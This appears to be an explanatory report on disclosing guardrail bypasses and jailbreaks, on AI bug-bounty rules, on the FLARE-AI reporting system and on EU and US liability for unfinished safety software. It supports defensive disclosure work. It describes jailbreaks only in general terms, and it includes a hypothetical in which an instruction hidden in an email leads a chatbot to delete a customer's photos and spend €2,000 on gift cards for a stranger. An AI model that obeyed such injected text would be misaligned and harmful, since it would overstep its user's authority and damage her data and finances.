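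If each report takes two hours to check, a maintainer spends about 13 hours to find one real vulnerability when 15% of reports are genuine, and 40 hours when 5% are. Removing rewards for reporting vulnerabilities gives people less reason to send unchecked reports, but it also means careful researchers don't get paid.

In April 2026, Stenberg said he was receiving less rubbish and many more good reports, which were taking him hours a day. Maintainers of the Linux kernel noticed a similar improvement. Better reports help users, but each one requires a fix, a test and often an advisory, so a small project may have more work than when it could reject most of what it received. Big companies can also have many flaws to fix. Security NEXT reported in August that Google had fixed 327 vulnerabilities in a single Chrome release.

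Maintainers can reduce the work of handling reports by asking for the exact version and a test that reproduces the problem, and by closing reports that lack them. People who use AI to find vulnerabilities could also send a proposed fix and confirm that they have run the test themselves. Even with these measures, a project may have too few maintainers to answer reports within a week or two. Its repository should then state this, so that researchers know to involve CERT/CC early and integrators can decide whether they are willing to write fixes themselves.

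## Is a guardrail bypass a vulnerability?

The cases so far each involved an identifiable piece of faulty code or a malicious file. Guardrail maintainers also receive reports of harmful text getting through even though the code did what its developers intended. AI companies mostly keep such reports out of their ordinary vulnerability programmes, and some researchers think this is a mistake. Classifying a bypass as a vulnerability affects who reads the report and whether users hear about the problem.

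### Three reports and what it means to fix them

The maintainer of the airline's guardrail might receive three reports. The first describes a configuration file that lets an attacker run code on the server. The second describes a method that gets most harmful requests past the guard model. The third contains a single abusive message that the guard model allowed.

All three describe flaws, but only the first is clearly a vulnerability. The maintainer can find the faulty lines, fix them and write a test that the old code fails and the new code passes. Everyone who installs the new version is safe from that attack.

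For the second report, there may be no faulty line of code to correct. The maintainer can retrain the guard model on examples of the method, lower the blocking threshold or add another check. Any of these changes may miss variations of the method or block more harmless messages. "Fixed" can therefore only mean that recall on new examples of the method has risen by a measured amount, with an acceptable increase in false positives.

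The third report may not need its own response. No guard model has perfect recall, so one miss is expected. The maintainer can save the message and look for patterns after collecting more of them.

A bypass can be hard to tell from a single error. A bypass has to work on many different harmful requests. One message that gets through 100 times in a row could still be only one error, because a guard model usually gives the same text the same score every time.

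Chatbots cause the opposite problem because their replies vary. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* says that when the company's security staff can't reproduce a report, they can't tell who made a mistake, or whether the behaviour appears only once in a hundred tries. At that rate, they would need about 300 tries for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

The maintainer should also check whether the guardrail ran and what verdict it gave. One apparent jailbreak in Anthropic's 2025 test turned out to be a coding error in the software around the classifier.

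### The case for calling it a vulnerability

The main argument for treating a bypass as a vulnerability is that a guardrail's only purpose is to protect against attacks. If an attacker knows a method that reliably defeats it, the guardrail no longer protects anyone from that attacker, even if its code runs correctly. Integrators rely on it for security, and those who don't hear about a bypass have no reason to add other protection.

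The CVE system offers a precedent for treating a guardrail bypass as a vulnerability, since one CVE covers a Proofpoint email filter that outsiders could learn to evade. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) counts it as one of only two CVEs related to machine learning. The paper must be using a narrow definition, because NemoClaw alone has more than two.

The CVE programme's definition of a vulnerability requires harm to confidentiality, integrity or availability. An insult that gets past the airline's guardrail harms none of these, but a hidden instruction that makes the chatbot reveal another customer's booking harms confidentiality, even if the same guard model missed both. By this definition, whether a bypass is a vulnerability depends on what the chatbot can access as well as on the guardrail.

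Part of the dispute is about vocabulary. Longpre and colleagues define both "hazard" and "vulnerability" as a set of conditions that may lead to an incident, but safety engineers commonly use the first word and security professionals the second. The OECD's AI incident monitor used both words after researchers bypassed Prompt-Guard, a guard model from Meta. Its entry, titled *Meta's AI Safety Model Vulnerability Exposed* (2024), classifies the bypass as an "AI hazard" because nobody had reported any actual harm.

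### The case against

The opposing view is that a guardrail bypass is not a vulnerability, because a statistical filter is expected to miss some inputs. Nobody requests a CVE when a spam message reaches their inbox. When Google began paying for reports of AI bugs in 2023, it excluded jailbreaks for three more practical reasons. A jailbreak typically affects only the user's own session. It is hard to tell whether two reports describe the same jailbreak, and Google rewards only the first reporter. There may also be infinitely many jailbreaks for any model, so preventing them all may be impossible.

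Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* similarly distinguish security vulnerabilities, which require a fix, from abuse risks, which are often inherent to useful features. For abuse risks, Google aims to limit exploitation at scale.

The first reason is weak for agents. If a stranger uses a web page to take control of the airline's chatbot, the victim is a customer who did nothing wrong.

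The third reason is also weaker than it looks, because software will probably always have bugs too, and programmers still fix the ones people report. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) dispute Google's view that repairs require long-term work, writing that some methods let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Both work in AI safety research, and Gleave's non-profit, FAR.AI, tests models for AI developers before release.

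The problem of duplicates is harder to answer. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes that vulnerabilities in machine learning are often hard to pinpoint because the models are shaped by data rather than a programmer's logic. A CVE record normally lists the affected versions and the fixed one. A bypass may affect every version to some degree, and the maintainer may never release one that fully fixes it. If every bypass had a CVE, companies' scanners would flag every guard model permanently and staff would learn to ignore the warnings. This is a good reason not to issue a CVE for each bypass, but it doesn't justify refusing the reports.

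### Testing against a published specification

A compromise would be to call a bypass a vulnerability when it pushes measured performance below a published specification. For example, a maintainer might specify a recall of at least 90% and a false-positive rate of at most 1% on a described set of messages. A bypass that brought recall below 90% would then count as a vulnerability.

The weakness of this rule is that overall recall is an average, so a new attack method hardly affects it at first. If recall is 10% on attacks that use the method and 95% on all others, overall recall is still 93.3% when 2% of attacks use the method. It falls below 90% only when about 6% of attacks use it, and reaches 52.5% when half do. The bypass would therefore count as a vulnerability only after it became popular with attackers, when a private report is least useful. A maintainer could also keep any bypass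 from counting as a vulnerability by publishing no specification.

A better specification would set a minimum, \(r_{\min}\), for the recall \(r_k\) on each method separately:

\[
r_k \ge r_{\min} \quad \text{for every reported method } k
\]

The maintainer would try each reported method on a standard set of harmful requests. Suppose the minimum recall is 80% and a method gets 30 of 100 requests through. The measured recall is 70% and the true figure is probably between 60% and 79%, so the guardrail has failed. If the method gets 3 of 10 through, the true figure could be between 35% and 93%, so the maintainer needs to test more requests. This version also distinguishes a bypass from a single error and defines a fix as a recall of at least 80% on new requests that use the same method. Some maintainers would have to publish an embarrassingly low minimum at first, but integrators would find it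 more useful than an average that makes the guardrail look better.

The rules for OpenAI's safety bounty require an attack that takes over a user's agent to work at least 50% of the time (OpenAI, 2026). This threshold helps staff sort reports but is a poor measure of danger. An attack that works 40% of the time would not qualify, yet someone who could make five independent attempts would have a 92% chance of succeeding at least once.

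A jailbreak's severity is separate from how often it works. Anthropic wrote in 2026 that there was no agreed framework for describing how severe a jailbreak is, and published a draft. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a scale with four measures: how much capability the attacker gains, how broad the gain is, how easily attackers can weaponize the jailbreak, and how easily they can discover it. SecurityBrief UK reports that a technique counts as severe only if it offers more than is already widely available or saves substantial expertise, time or resources. A jailbreak can therefore become less severe as other tools improve.

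These measures suit a company that controls both the model and its safeguards. The maintainer of an open-source guard model doesn't know what the model will protect. The same bypass might let rude messages through at one company and expose customers' bookings at another, so the maintainer can measure how often the bypass works, but the integrator has to judge the harm.

### What the large companies accept

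The companies' rules mostly cover their own models and hosted products, so they are only a rough guide for open-source maintainers.

| Company | Jailbreaks in its public programmes | Other routes |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Excluded, with case-by-case exceptions | Private bounty for universal biology jailbreaks |
| Anthropic | Accepts cyber jailbreaks in Claude Fable 5, without payment | Email address for other jailbreaks; bounty by application |
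| Google | Excluded | Feedback forms inside its products |
| Meta | Excluded, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave | None that they identify |

OpenAI launched its safety bounty in March 2026 for risks that don't meet the criteria for a security vulnerability. Its safety and security teams can transfer reports to each other, so a reporter who chooses the wrong programme shouldn't have to start again. OpenAI excludes jailbreaks that produce only rude language or information that is easy to find online. It may reward other flaws if they lead directly to harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". It makes an exception for biology, where it offers up to $50,000 for a universal jailbreak in a private programme.

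According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, Google excluded prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues from the programme it announced in October 2025. But Longpre and colleagues report that Google accepts three of its four categories of prompt attack and sends content violations elsewhere. The likely explanation is that Google accepts attacks that affect somebody's account or data and excludes those that only produce forbidden text.

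Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried Google's feedback forms. A "thumbs-down" on a reply brought no acknowledgement, and the form for legal complaints did not guarantee any action. Neither form let them describe a method instead of a single bad reply, so both are poorly suited to reporting a bypass.

Microsoft has run an AI bounty since 2023, according to Longpre and colleagues. NVIDIA publishes security bulletins about coding errors in NemoClaw, whereas in 2023 it treated the bypasses of NeMo Guardrails as feedback on an unfinished product.

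The companies also differ on secrecy. People who join Anthropic's private jailbreak bounty must sign a non-disclosure agreement and may not reveal jailbreaks without permission, even resolved ones. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote similar terms from OpenAI. Google requires time to repair a problem before it pays a reward, but says "we buy bugs, not silence". That is a good policy, though it is of limited use to people who find jailbreaks, because Google doesn't pay for those.

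Anthropic's programme for cyber jailbreaks is more open. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say anyone can submit a report without an NDA, tell other affected companies and publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. They attribute this openness to outside pressure, because the US government had shut down access to Fable 5 days after launch, over an alleged cyber jailbreak. They may be right, but Anthropic may also have considered cyber jailbreaks safer to discuss than ones that help people build biological weapons.

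They go too far when they write that a researcher outside the bounties has nowhere to report a weapons-related jailbreak directly and safely. Anthropic's disclosure policy gives an email address for jailbreaks and asks for enough detail to reproduce them. But the address doesn't guarantee a reply or give the researcher legal protection.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre and AI Security Institute support wider reporting of safeguard bypasses. They think disclosure programmes could help keep safeguards effective after release, but warn that sorting the reports could take a lot of work, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*. Professional Security reports that they also advise developers to have mature security management in place first, because developers without it might mishandle the reports.

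That warning applies especially to small open-source projects. A maintainer could reduce the work by publishing a test script that runs any bypass method against a standard set of requests. Reporters would include the results in their reports, and the maintainer would rerun the script only for reports that show recall below the minimum.

### A rejected claim and an unanswered report

In 2026 Anthropic rejected a public claim that somebody had jailbroken Fable 5. According to OffSeq's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, the company said the attack wasn't a true jailbreak because it had not bypassed the separate classifiers that protect high-risk subjects. Anthropic also said that some of the published replies did not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general, publicly available information. OffSeq collects security news from other sources, so its summary is weaker evidence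 than Anthropic's own statement would be.

Both sides could have been partly right. A model may answer a request it would normally refuse while the classifiers correctly detect no serious danger. Whether that counts as a bypass depends on which layer was supposed to stop the answer. The same dispute will arise over open-source toolkits with several layers unless their maintainers document what each layer is for.

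By contrast, xAI, now called SpaceXAI, sent Barton-Cooper only an automated reply when he reported a universal jailbreak in October 2025. He used the address the company gives for safety problems and included evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon. The company may have acted on the report without telling him, but he had no way to know whether to wait, try another contact or warn other developers.

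### From flaw disclosure to FLARE-AI

In 2024 researchers proposed "coordinated flaw disclosure", an adaptation of coordinated vulnerability disclosure for machine learning. They defined a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside the defined intent and scope of the model's design. A reporter would therefore compare the model with its documentation and wouldn't need to find a coding error. Organisers tested the idea that year at DEF CON, a large hacking conference. According to Longpre and colleagues, participants received documents stating the model's intent and scope and prepared statistically valid reports, and an independent panel settled disputes. This is close to the specification test, with the useful addition that the developer doesn't judge its own model.

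In 2025, Longpre and other researchers called for standard flaw reports and better protection for the people who write them. Bugcrowd, which runs bug bounties for other companies, has described similar measures. Each report would include system details, timestamps, a description and steps to reproduce the flaw. Companies would state what researchers may test and exempt them from liability if they stayed within those limits.

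Longpre and colleagues presented FLARE-AI, an attempt to build such a system, at a leading machine-learning conference in 2026. They first surveyed 12 existing reporting systems. Only 3 allowed anonymous reports. Nine had a process for public disclosure and 8 had one for coordinating with other organisations, but these counts don't show how often anyone uses those processes. The researchers found little evidence that AI developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors.

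| System | What it accepts | Required fields | Total fields | Anonymous reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Bugcrowd form | Vulnerabilities in OpenAI's systems | 4 | 7 | No |
| Anthropic's HackerOne form | Vulnerabilities in Anthropic's systems | 5 | 9–20 | Yes |
| Google's AI bounty | Vulnerabilities in Google's systems | 8–9 | 10–12 | No |
| CERT/CC | Vulnerabilities in any system | 13 | 23–29 | Yes |
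| CISA | Security incidents in any system | 18–20 | 28–45 | No |
| MITRE ATLAS | All incidents in any system | 15 | 53 | No |
| AI Incident Database | Hazards, vulnerabilities and incidents in any system | 7 | 19 | Yes |
| FLARE-AI | Hazards, vulnerabilities and incidents in any system | 6 | 17–30 | Yes |

Most forms ask only for the model's name, but developers told the researchers that they need its version and whether the reporter used it through a website, another company's product or a direct connection. A report about an open-source guardrail would also need the configuration and the blocking threshold, because a bypass that works at one threshold may fail at another.

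Between June and August 2025, the researchers consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and NVIDIA. People who find flaws wanted a short form, while those who receive reports wanted more detail. The researchers compromised on a form with six required fields that shows further questions only when relevant.

The form starts with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does involve such material, the reporter gets guidance on which authorities to contact and can't continue with the normal form, since even possessing the evidence may be a crime. The first two answers determine whether the report becomes a real-world incident, a security incident, a vulnerability or a hazard.

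On FLARE-AI's form, a guardrail bypass that a researcher finds before it causes harm would presumably become a vulnerability report, because an attacker could use it and the form does not require a coding error. If a guardrail blocks a harmless question by mistake, and the block causes no harm, it would probably become a hazard report. FLARE-AI in effect uses the broad meaning of "vulnerability", at least for deciding who should read a report.

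The reporter can download the finished report without leaving a copy on FLARE-AI's servers, or send it to several organisations at once. The software suggests recipients based on the reporter's answers, adding the developers of any model named, CERT/CC for security vulnerabilities, and incident databases for harm that has already happened. It produces a machine-readable report and can convert it for several existing databases.

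FLARE-AI should save reporters a lot of repeated typing. There is no evidence yet that it leads to faster fixes, and Longpre and colleagues list this as future research. Security researchers also warned them that reports with slightly different prompts could flood the system, which is the same problem Google has with duplicates. Sending each report to ten organisations could make this problem worse.

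### Legal protection for researchers

A researcher who tests a company's chatbot for bypasses may break the company's terms of use by asking for harmful content. A legal safe harbour protects researchers from legal action if they act in good faith and follow stated conditions. In a disclosure policy, it usually means that the company permits testing of certain systems and promises not to sue over that testing.

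The promise covers only what falls within the policy's scope. Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that researchers who report jailbreaks may lack clear protection because companies often exclude jailbreaks from their security programmes. A company could solve this by protecting the research without paying for the results. Google does something similar in its rules on prohibited uses of generative AI, which allow exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific and artistic purposes.

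The law also provides some protection. Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids getting around technical locks on copyrighted works, but the Copyright Office has approved limited exemptions for research. A company's own promise cannot bind a prosecutor or another company, or protect a researcher who keeps material that is illegal to possess whatever the purpose.

Open-source tools avoid much of this difficulty. A researcher can download a guard model and test it on her own computer without touching anyone's service. The Apache and MIT licences let her do this without asking the maintainer, although some models have licences that restrict their use. To try the same bypass on the airline's live chatbot, she needs the airline's permission, which the guard model's maintainer cannot give.

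### When one bypass affects many vendors

A bypass of a popular guard model may affect every toolkit that includes the model and every product built on those toolkits. The same method may also work on competing models. The person who finds the bypass usually has to notify each developer separately, and an NDA with the first may leave her unsure whether she can tell the others.

She should first test which products the method affects, testing only where she has permission, and then notify all their maintainers on the same day and give them the same publication date. Otherwise, the first company to release a fix may reveal the problem to attackers before the others know about it. CERT/CC has experience coordinating such disclosures, and FLARE-AI can send reports to it.

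Each additional recipient of a bypass report makes a leak more likely. If 20 companies each had an independent 2% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak would be 33%. Telling fewer companies would reduce the risk but leave the others' users unprotected. A better compromise is to notify all affected developers but give the working prompts only to the people who need to reproduce the bypass.

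Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse that would grade jailbreaks, notify all affected developers and relevant government bodies together, and set a limited period of secrecy. They also mention an agreement to share such information among members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The agreement could help those companies, but a small open-source project would need another way to receive warnings. Open-source maintainers also rarely have a list of the companies that use their code, so they can reach most of them only by publishing an advisory.

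### How much to publish without a full fix

When a maintainer has fixed a coding error, publishing the details does little harm to people who have updated. The details of a bypass may remain useful to attackers for years, because retraining is imperfect and older copies of the guard model remain in use. But publishing nothing leaves integrators relying on a check that a known method defeats.

The first notice should state which versions are affected, what kind of content can get through and how often the method worked in testing. It should also suggest something integrators can do immediately, such as requiring human approval before the chatbot pays a refund. The notice can include all of this without revealing the prompts. Barton-Cooper and Gleave similarly recommend that NDAs cover full prompts and harmful replies but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or an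 agreed period.

The agreed period matters because a full fix may never arrive. Anthropic's rules for publishing flaws it finds in other organisations' software let it shorten the delay if the details are already public or would help defenders stop attacks. It may extend the delay if the repair is unusually hard to install or affects unusually many users. A maintainer could apply the same considerations to a bypass, as long as they also set a final date for the general notice.

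Integrators will still want to know whether a retrained guard model protects their own product. The maintainer can publish the model's recall on the bypass method before and after retraining, along with the change in false positives. It can also offer the test prompts privately to integrators it can identify. If attackers are already sharing the prompts, the maintainer should give every integrator enough detail to run the test.

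## Who is responsible when unfinished safety software is used in a product?

If an unfinished guardrail fails inside a paid product, the company that sells the product will usually be held responsible, at least in the European Union. A maintainer who gave the guardrail away and earns nothing from it has few legal duties there, and the "alpha" label protects the maintainer more than it protects the company.

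Suppose a company sells consumers a personal-assistant chatbot for €10 a month. The chatbot can read a customer's email, organise her files and make purchases. The company builds in a free guardrail to catch hostile instructions in emails. The guardrail's maintainer published it under the Apache 2.0 licence with a warning that it is alpha software and not for production. An engineer reads the warning, but the company launches anyway in January 2028, when all the EU rules below apply. The guardrail has a coding error that makes it count a crashed check as a pass. When a check crashes on an email from a stranger, the chatbot follows the instructions hidden in the email. It deletes the customer's family photographs and spends €2,000 of her money on gift cards for the stranger.

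### What the Apache licence excludes

The maintainer's first defence is the licence, which applies the same terms to finished and unfinished software. Section 7 of Apache 2.0 disclaims any warranty and makes users responsible for deciding whether the software suits their needs. Section 8 excludes the contributors' liability for damages, including those caused by negligence. If the company has to compensate the customer, it therefore has little chance of recovering the money from the maintainer.

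Neither clause applies where the law requires otherwise or where the maintainer has agreed otherwise in writing. Section 8 gives deliberate and grossly negligent acts as examples of the legal exception. In Germany, nobody can exclude liability in advance for harm they cause on purpose. A maintainer who knew that crashed checks counted as passes and hid it would be in a much worse position than one who had overlooked the error. A paid support contract may also include promises that the free licence does not.

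The customer never accepted the licence. Section 8 limits contributors' liability towards "You", meaning whoever uses the permissions in the licence, and she has only used the company's chatbot. The clause may not stop her from suing the maintainer, but she would need a legal basis other than the licence, such as negligence. She would find it hard to show that someone who gave code away and told people not to rely on it owed her a duty of care.

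Her claim against the company is simpler because she paid it for a service. EU consumer law requires paid digital services to be as secure as consumers can reasonably expect, and a general disclaimer in the company's terms does not remove that duty. Blaming software it chose to use is unlikely to help the company either. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger its chatbot had misinformed about a discount, and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The parallel is imperfect, because that was a small claim about wrong information and did not involve a guardrail.

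### The EU's rule for test versions

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security requirements for software and connected hardware on the EU market. Manufacturers have had to report certain security problems since 11 September 2026, and most of their other duties start on 11 December 2027. The EU's legal database shows that the Act has changed since publication, but these dates had not moved by September 2026, according to *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026), an article on the independent guide cyberresilienceact.eu.

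The Act has a rule for software such as the alpha guardrail. EU countries may not block unfinished software for failing the security requirements if the manufacturer offers it only for as long as testing requires. The software must also have a visible sign stating that it does not comply with the Act and will be available only for testing. In a recital, an explanatory passage at the start of the law, the EU lists alpha versions, beta versions and release candidates as examples. It expects manufacturers to assess the risks before releasing them, meet the security requirements as far as possible, and handle vulnerabilities.

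An ordinary alpha label would not be enough, because "not production-ready" is neither of the two statements the Act requires. The time limit could be a bigger problem, because the Act does not give a number of days and safety tools can stay unfinished for years. NeMo Guardrails was in beta for about 29 months, during which NVIDIA named companies using it. A manufacturer in that position would find it hard to argue that the software was available only for testing.

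The chip maker Microchip goes further in *Securing the Intangibles*, which says that unfinished code shared for testing or review is not "placed on the market". That is plausible for code that a developer sends privately to a few testers. It is probably not true of every public alpha, because the EU would then have had little need for a special rule with conditions.

The chatbot company cannot use this exception. It sells the chatbot for everyday use, so a label on one component does not make the whole product a test version. Calling the chatbot itself a "beta" would not help while the company kept selling it for everyday use.

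### When does free software count as commercial?

Many maintainers will not need the testing exception, because the Act covers only software supplied in the course of a commercial activity. Its main rules do not apply to open-source software that the manufacturer does not monetise. According to the recitals, however, a developer can monetise software without charging for it, for example by selling technical support for more than it costs to provide, requiring personal data for purposes unrelated to security or compatibility, or providing a platform through which the developer sells other services.

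On 27 July 2026, the European Commission published guidance on how it interprets these rules. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the guidance as adopted, but cyberresilienceact.eu's *European Commission guidance on the CRA* calls it an approved draft that will be formally adopted once all the translations are ready. Either way, it isn't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but national authorities are likely to follow the guidance.

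The Commission is more lenient than the recitals suggest. According to Orrick, it does not treat software as commercial merely because users can buy support separately. It also accepts donation links, even if donations exceed the project's costs, unless the donations are in effect a price for access. These readings should reassure small projects, but a court could take a stricter view.

| Who publishes the guardrail? | Position under the Act |
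|---|---|
| A programmer who contributes code but does not control releases | No duties |
| An individual who gives it away and earns nothing from it | Outside the Act |
| A company with a free version and a paid version | Steward for the free version, manufacturer for the paid one |
| A company that charges for it or monetises it in another way | Manufacturer, with the full set of duties |

A steward is an organisation that provides sustained support for open-source software, keeps it viable and intends it for commercial use by others. Stewards have much lighter duties than manufacturers. They must have a documented cybersecurity policy that covers how developers handle vulnerabilities, and must cooperate with the authorities. They must also report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting, to the extent that they are involved in the software's development. Authorities cannot fine them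 for breaking these rules.

On the Commission's reading, NVIDIA would probably be a manufacturer for its paid NeMo Guardrails microservice and a steward for the free library. 0DIN's scanner is harder to classify because 0DIN gives the program away but sells subscriptions to attack information, which resembles the recital's example of a platform for selling other services. It is less clear whether giving away a sandbox in the hope of selling processors also counts, and courts have not yet decided.

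The difference between manufacturers and stewards would matter in an attack like the one on Guardrails AI in May 2026, which happened before reporting became compulsory. A manufacturer must report severe incidents, including malicious code getting into a product, within 24 hours. A steward must report such incidents only if they affect systems it provides for developing the software. If the attacker got in only through an account on PyPI, which the steward doesn't run, the steward might have no duty to report the attack.

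### Why it matters whether the chatbot is an app

The company is the manufacturer of a product under the Act if customers install the chatbot as an app, but a chatbot they use only in a browser generally isn't a product, even if both versions contain the same guardrail with the same coding error. The European Commission's *FAQs on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2025) also exclude standalone software that a company runs as an online service. A medium-sized or large provider of a browser service may still have duties under a separate EU directive on network security.

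The Act covers the app and some of the software on the company's servers. It covers remote processing that the app needs for one of its functions, if the manufacturer designed that processing or had it designed. The server program that reads emails would qualify, and presumably the guardrail inside it would too. A language model hosted by an independent supplier would normally not qualify, because the company is not responsible for developing it.

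The company must exercise due diligence when it builds in outside components, including free ones whose maintainers have no duties under the Act. The European Union suggests four kinds of check, and how many the company needs depends on the risk:

- Does the component have a CE mark, the manufacturer's declaration that it meets EU requirements? A free alpha almost certainly does not.
- Does it receive regular security updates? An alpha that is six weeks old has hardly any history to check.
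- Do public databases list known vulnerabilities in it? An empty record may only mean that nobody has looked.
- Does it pass additional security tests? This check is the most useful one for the guardrail, because the company could have found the error by making a check crash.

The Act does not ban alpha components. According to Orrick, the company is responsible for whether the finished chatbot complies, not for whether the guardrail complies by itself. It can't justify a weak component by its tolerance for risk or by the cost of a better one. The warning should therefore have led to more testing. If the company did none, it would have trouble showing due diligence.

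Once the company finds the error, it must tell the maintainer, fix the problem in its own product and share any fix it has written. It must keep handling vulnerabilities for at least five years, unless people are likely to use the chatbot for less time. If the maintainer abandons the guardrail after one year, the company may have to replace it or repair it itself for another four. A company that breaks the main duties can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

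### Twenty-four hours to report

The deadlines are short when a vulnerability is "actively exploited", which means there is reliable evidence that an attacker has used it in a system without the owner's permission. Suppose the company's engineers establish at 9 a.m. on a Monday that the stranger's email exploited the coding error. The company has until 9 a.m. on Tuesday to send an early warning, and until 9 a.m. on Thursday to send a fuller notification describing the vulnerability and what users can do. If it releases a fix on Friday, the final report is due within 14 days of the release.

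The reports go to a national cybersecurity response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, through a platform that opened on 11 September 2026. The company must also inform the affected customers, but the Act sets no deadline in hours for doing so. These duties would apply even if the company had launched the chatbot in 2026, because they cover products on the market before December 2027 (Jones Day, 2026).

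The 24-hour reporting deadline runs from when the company becomes aware of the exploitation. The Commission considers a company aware once an initial assessment has reached a reasonable degree of certainty. According to cyberresilienceact.eu, the platform does not record this moment for an exploited vulnerability, so the company needs to keep its own record of who knew what and when. Authorities cannot fine small companies for missing the 24-hour deadline, but this exemption does not cover the later reports.

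Under the Act, reporting a failure does not by itself increase the company's liability, but the customer can still sue over the reported failure.

The 24-hour rule does not replace coordinated vulnerability disclosure. When HiddenLayer privately reported the vulnerability in Guardrails AI in 2024, there was no sign that attackers were using it. A similar report today would not trigger the 24-hour deadline, and the parties would still have to agree on a publication date.

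It is less clear whether a bypass counts as a vulnerability. The European Union defines a vulnerability as "a weakness, susceptibility or flaw" that a cyber threat can exploit, which does not require a coding error. A bypass could well count if a stranger had got the same instructions past a guardrail that was working as designed and the chatbot had deleted the same photographs, but probably not if it had only produced rude text. If regulators read this definition broadly, a company may have to report each newly exploited bypass within a day, even though it has no complete fix.

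### Who pays for the photographs?

The Cyber Resilience Act regulates security but does not give the customer compensation. She can seek it under the EU's Product Liability Directive (2024/2853), which makes manufacturers liable for damage from defective products even if they were not at fault. The directive applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026.

The directive treats software as a product no matter how it is delivered, including as an online service. The company could avoid most of the Cyber Resilience Act by offering the chatbot only in a browser, but it could still be liable to the customer under this directive.

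The customer can claim for the photographs, because the directive covers the destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. If she can restore them from a backup for free, she may have no loss that the directive compensates. If she can't, she can claim the cost of recovering them, while compensation for their sentimental value depends on national law. The €2,000 is a purely financial loss, which the directive does not cover.

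The directive exempts open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, so the customer could not use the directive against a maintainer who earned nothing from the guardrail. According to a recital, a manufacturer that builds such software into a commercial product can still be liable for defects in it. If the maintainer had sold the guardrail, the customer could have claimed the full amount from either the maintainer or the manufacturer.

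According to another recital, warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, so the company could not rely on having told customers that some components were experimental. The directive also does not let it exclude liability by contract, and the stranger's part in the damage does not reduce what it owes the customer. The company could still argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, but that argument would be weak for a coding error that an engineer could have found in an afternoon.

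The directive is too new for courts to have settled whether a guardrail is defective when a harmful message bypasses it. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect, and courts must consider whether a product meant to prevent damage failed to do so. On a strict reading, a guardrail could be defective whenever it misses a harmful message. But no guard model catches every harmful message, and a court might decide that people are entitled to expect only a reasonable level of protection. It might then look at the chatbot as a whole and ask why the company let it delete files or spend money without the customer's approval.

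EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to pass national laws that put the directive into effect. If the customer's country is late, she generally cannot rely on the directive against a private company, although courts should interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can. A company that sells across the EU has to check each country's law, because some rules, such as those on compensation for distress, will still differ.

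### Exclusions in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act (2024/1689) excludes AI systems developed and used solely for scientific research. It also excludes research, testing and development before a system reaches the market, except testing in real-world conditions. These exclusions might cover the maintainer's laboratory work on a guard model, but the company could not avoid the Act by calling its first thousand paying customers testers.

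Free, open-source AI systems are also outside the Act, unless they are high-risk, fall under its prohibitions or have to meet its transparency rules. This exemption would usually cover the guardrail, but it does not cover the chatbot, which the company sells as a closed product with one free component. Under the Act, the company must, for example, make sure customers know they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious.

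If the company instead sold a chatbot for screening job applicants, which is a high-risk use, it would normally need written agreements requiring its component suppliers to provide the information and help it needed to comply. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. The company would therefore have to meet the requirements for high-risk systems without being able to demand documents from the guardrail's maintainer.

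### An accuracy claim in the United States

Suppose the company also sells the chatbot in the United States and advertises that it "blocks 98% of malicious instructions", a figure it copied from the guardrail's README. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive commercial claims and expects companies to have evidence for what they advertise.

The FTC has already dealt with a similar claim by Workado, which advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the FTC, independent testing found 53% accuracy on general-purpose text, and the model behind the tool had been trained to work well only on academic writing. In August 2025 the FTC finalised an order that forbids Workado from making claims about how well such products work without competent and reliable evidence. The case matters to developers who quote only their best test result, because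 guard models do badly on unfamiliar prompts much as Workado's tool did on unfamiliar text.

The order was a settlement that binds Workado, not a court ruling on how much evidence an AI company needs. But it suggests that the company in the example should test the guardrail on its own customers' emails before advertising a figure.

An alpha label in the repository would be a weak defence against such a complaint, because buyers may read only the product page. The FTC advises online advertisers that a disclosure can qualify a claim but cannot correct a false one. Customers cannot sue under the FTC Act, so they would have to rely on state law.

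### The €2,000 and the label

The customer needs a claim in contract or negligence under national law to recover the €2,000. In a negligence case, she has to show that the company was careless, and the alpha label would help her. The maintainer had told the company in writing not to use the guardrail in production, and an engineer had read the warning. The company could reply that it had tested the guardrail thoroughly and added other protection, such as a spending limit. If it has no record of doing either, the warning may be the strongest evidence against it.

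| Question | Does the alpha label change the answer? | How settled is it? |
|---|---|---|
| Can EU authorities block the guardrail for failing the security requirements? | Yes, if the release is only for testing and has the two required statements | Clear in the text, but with no fixed time limit |
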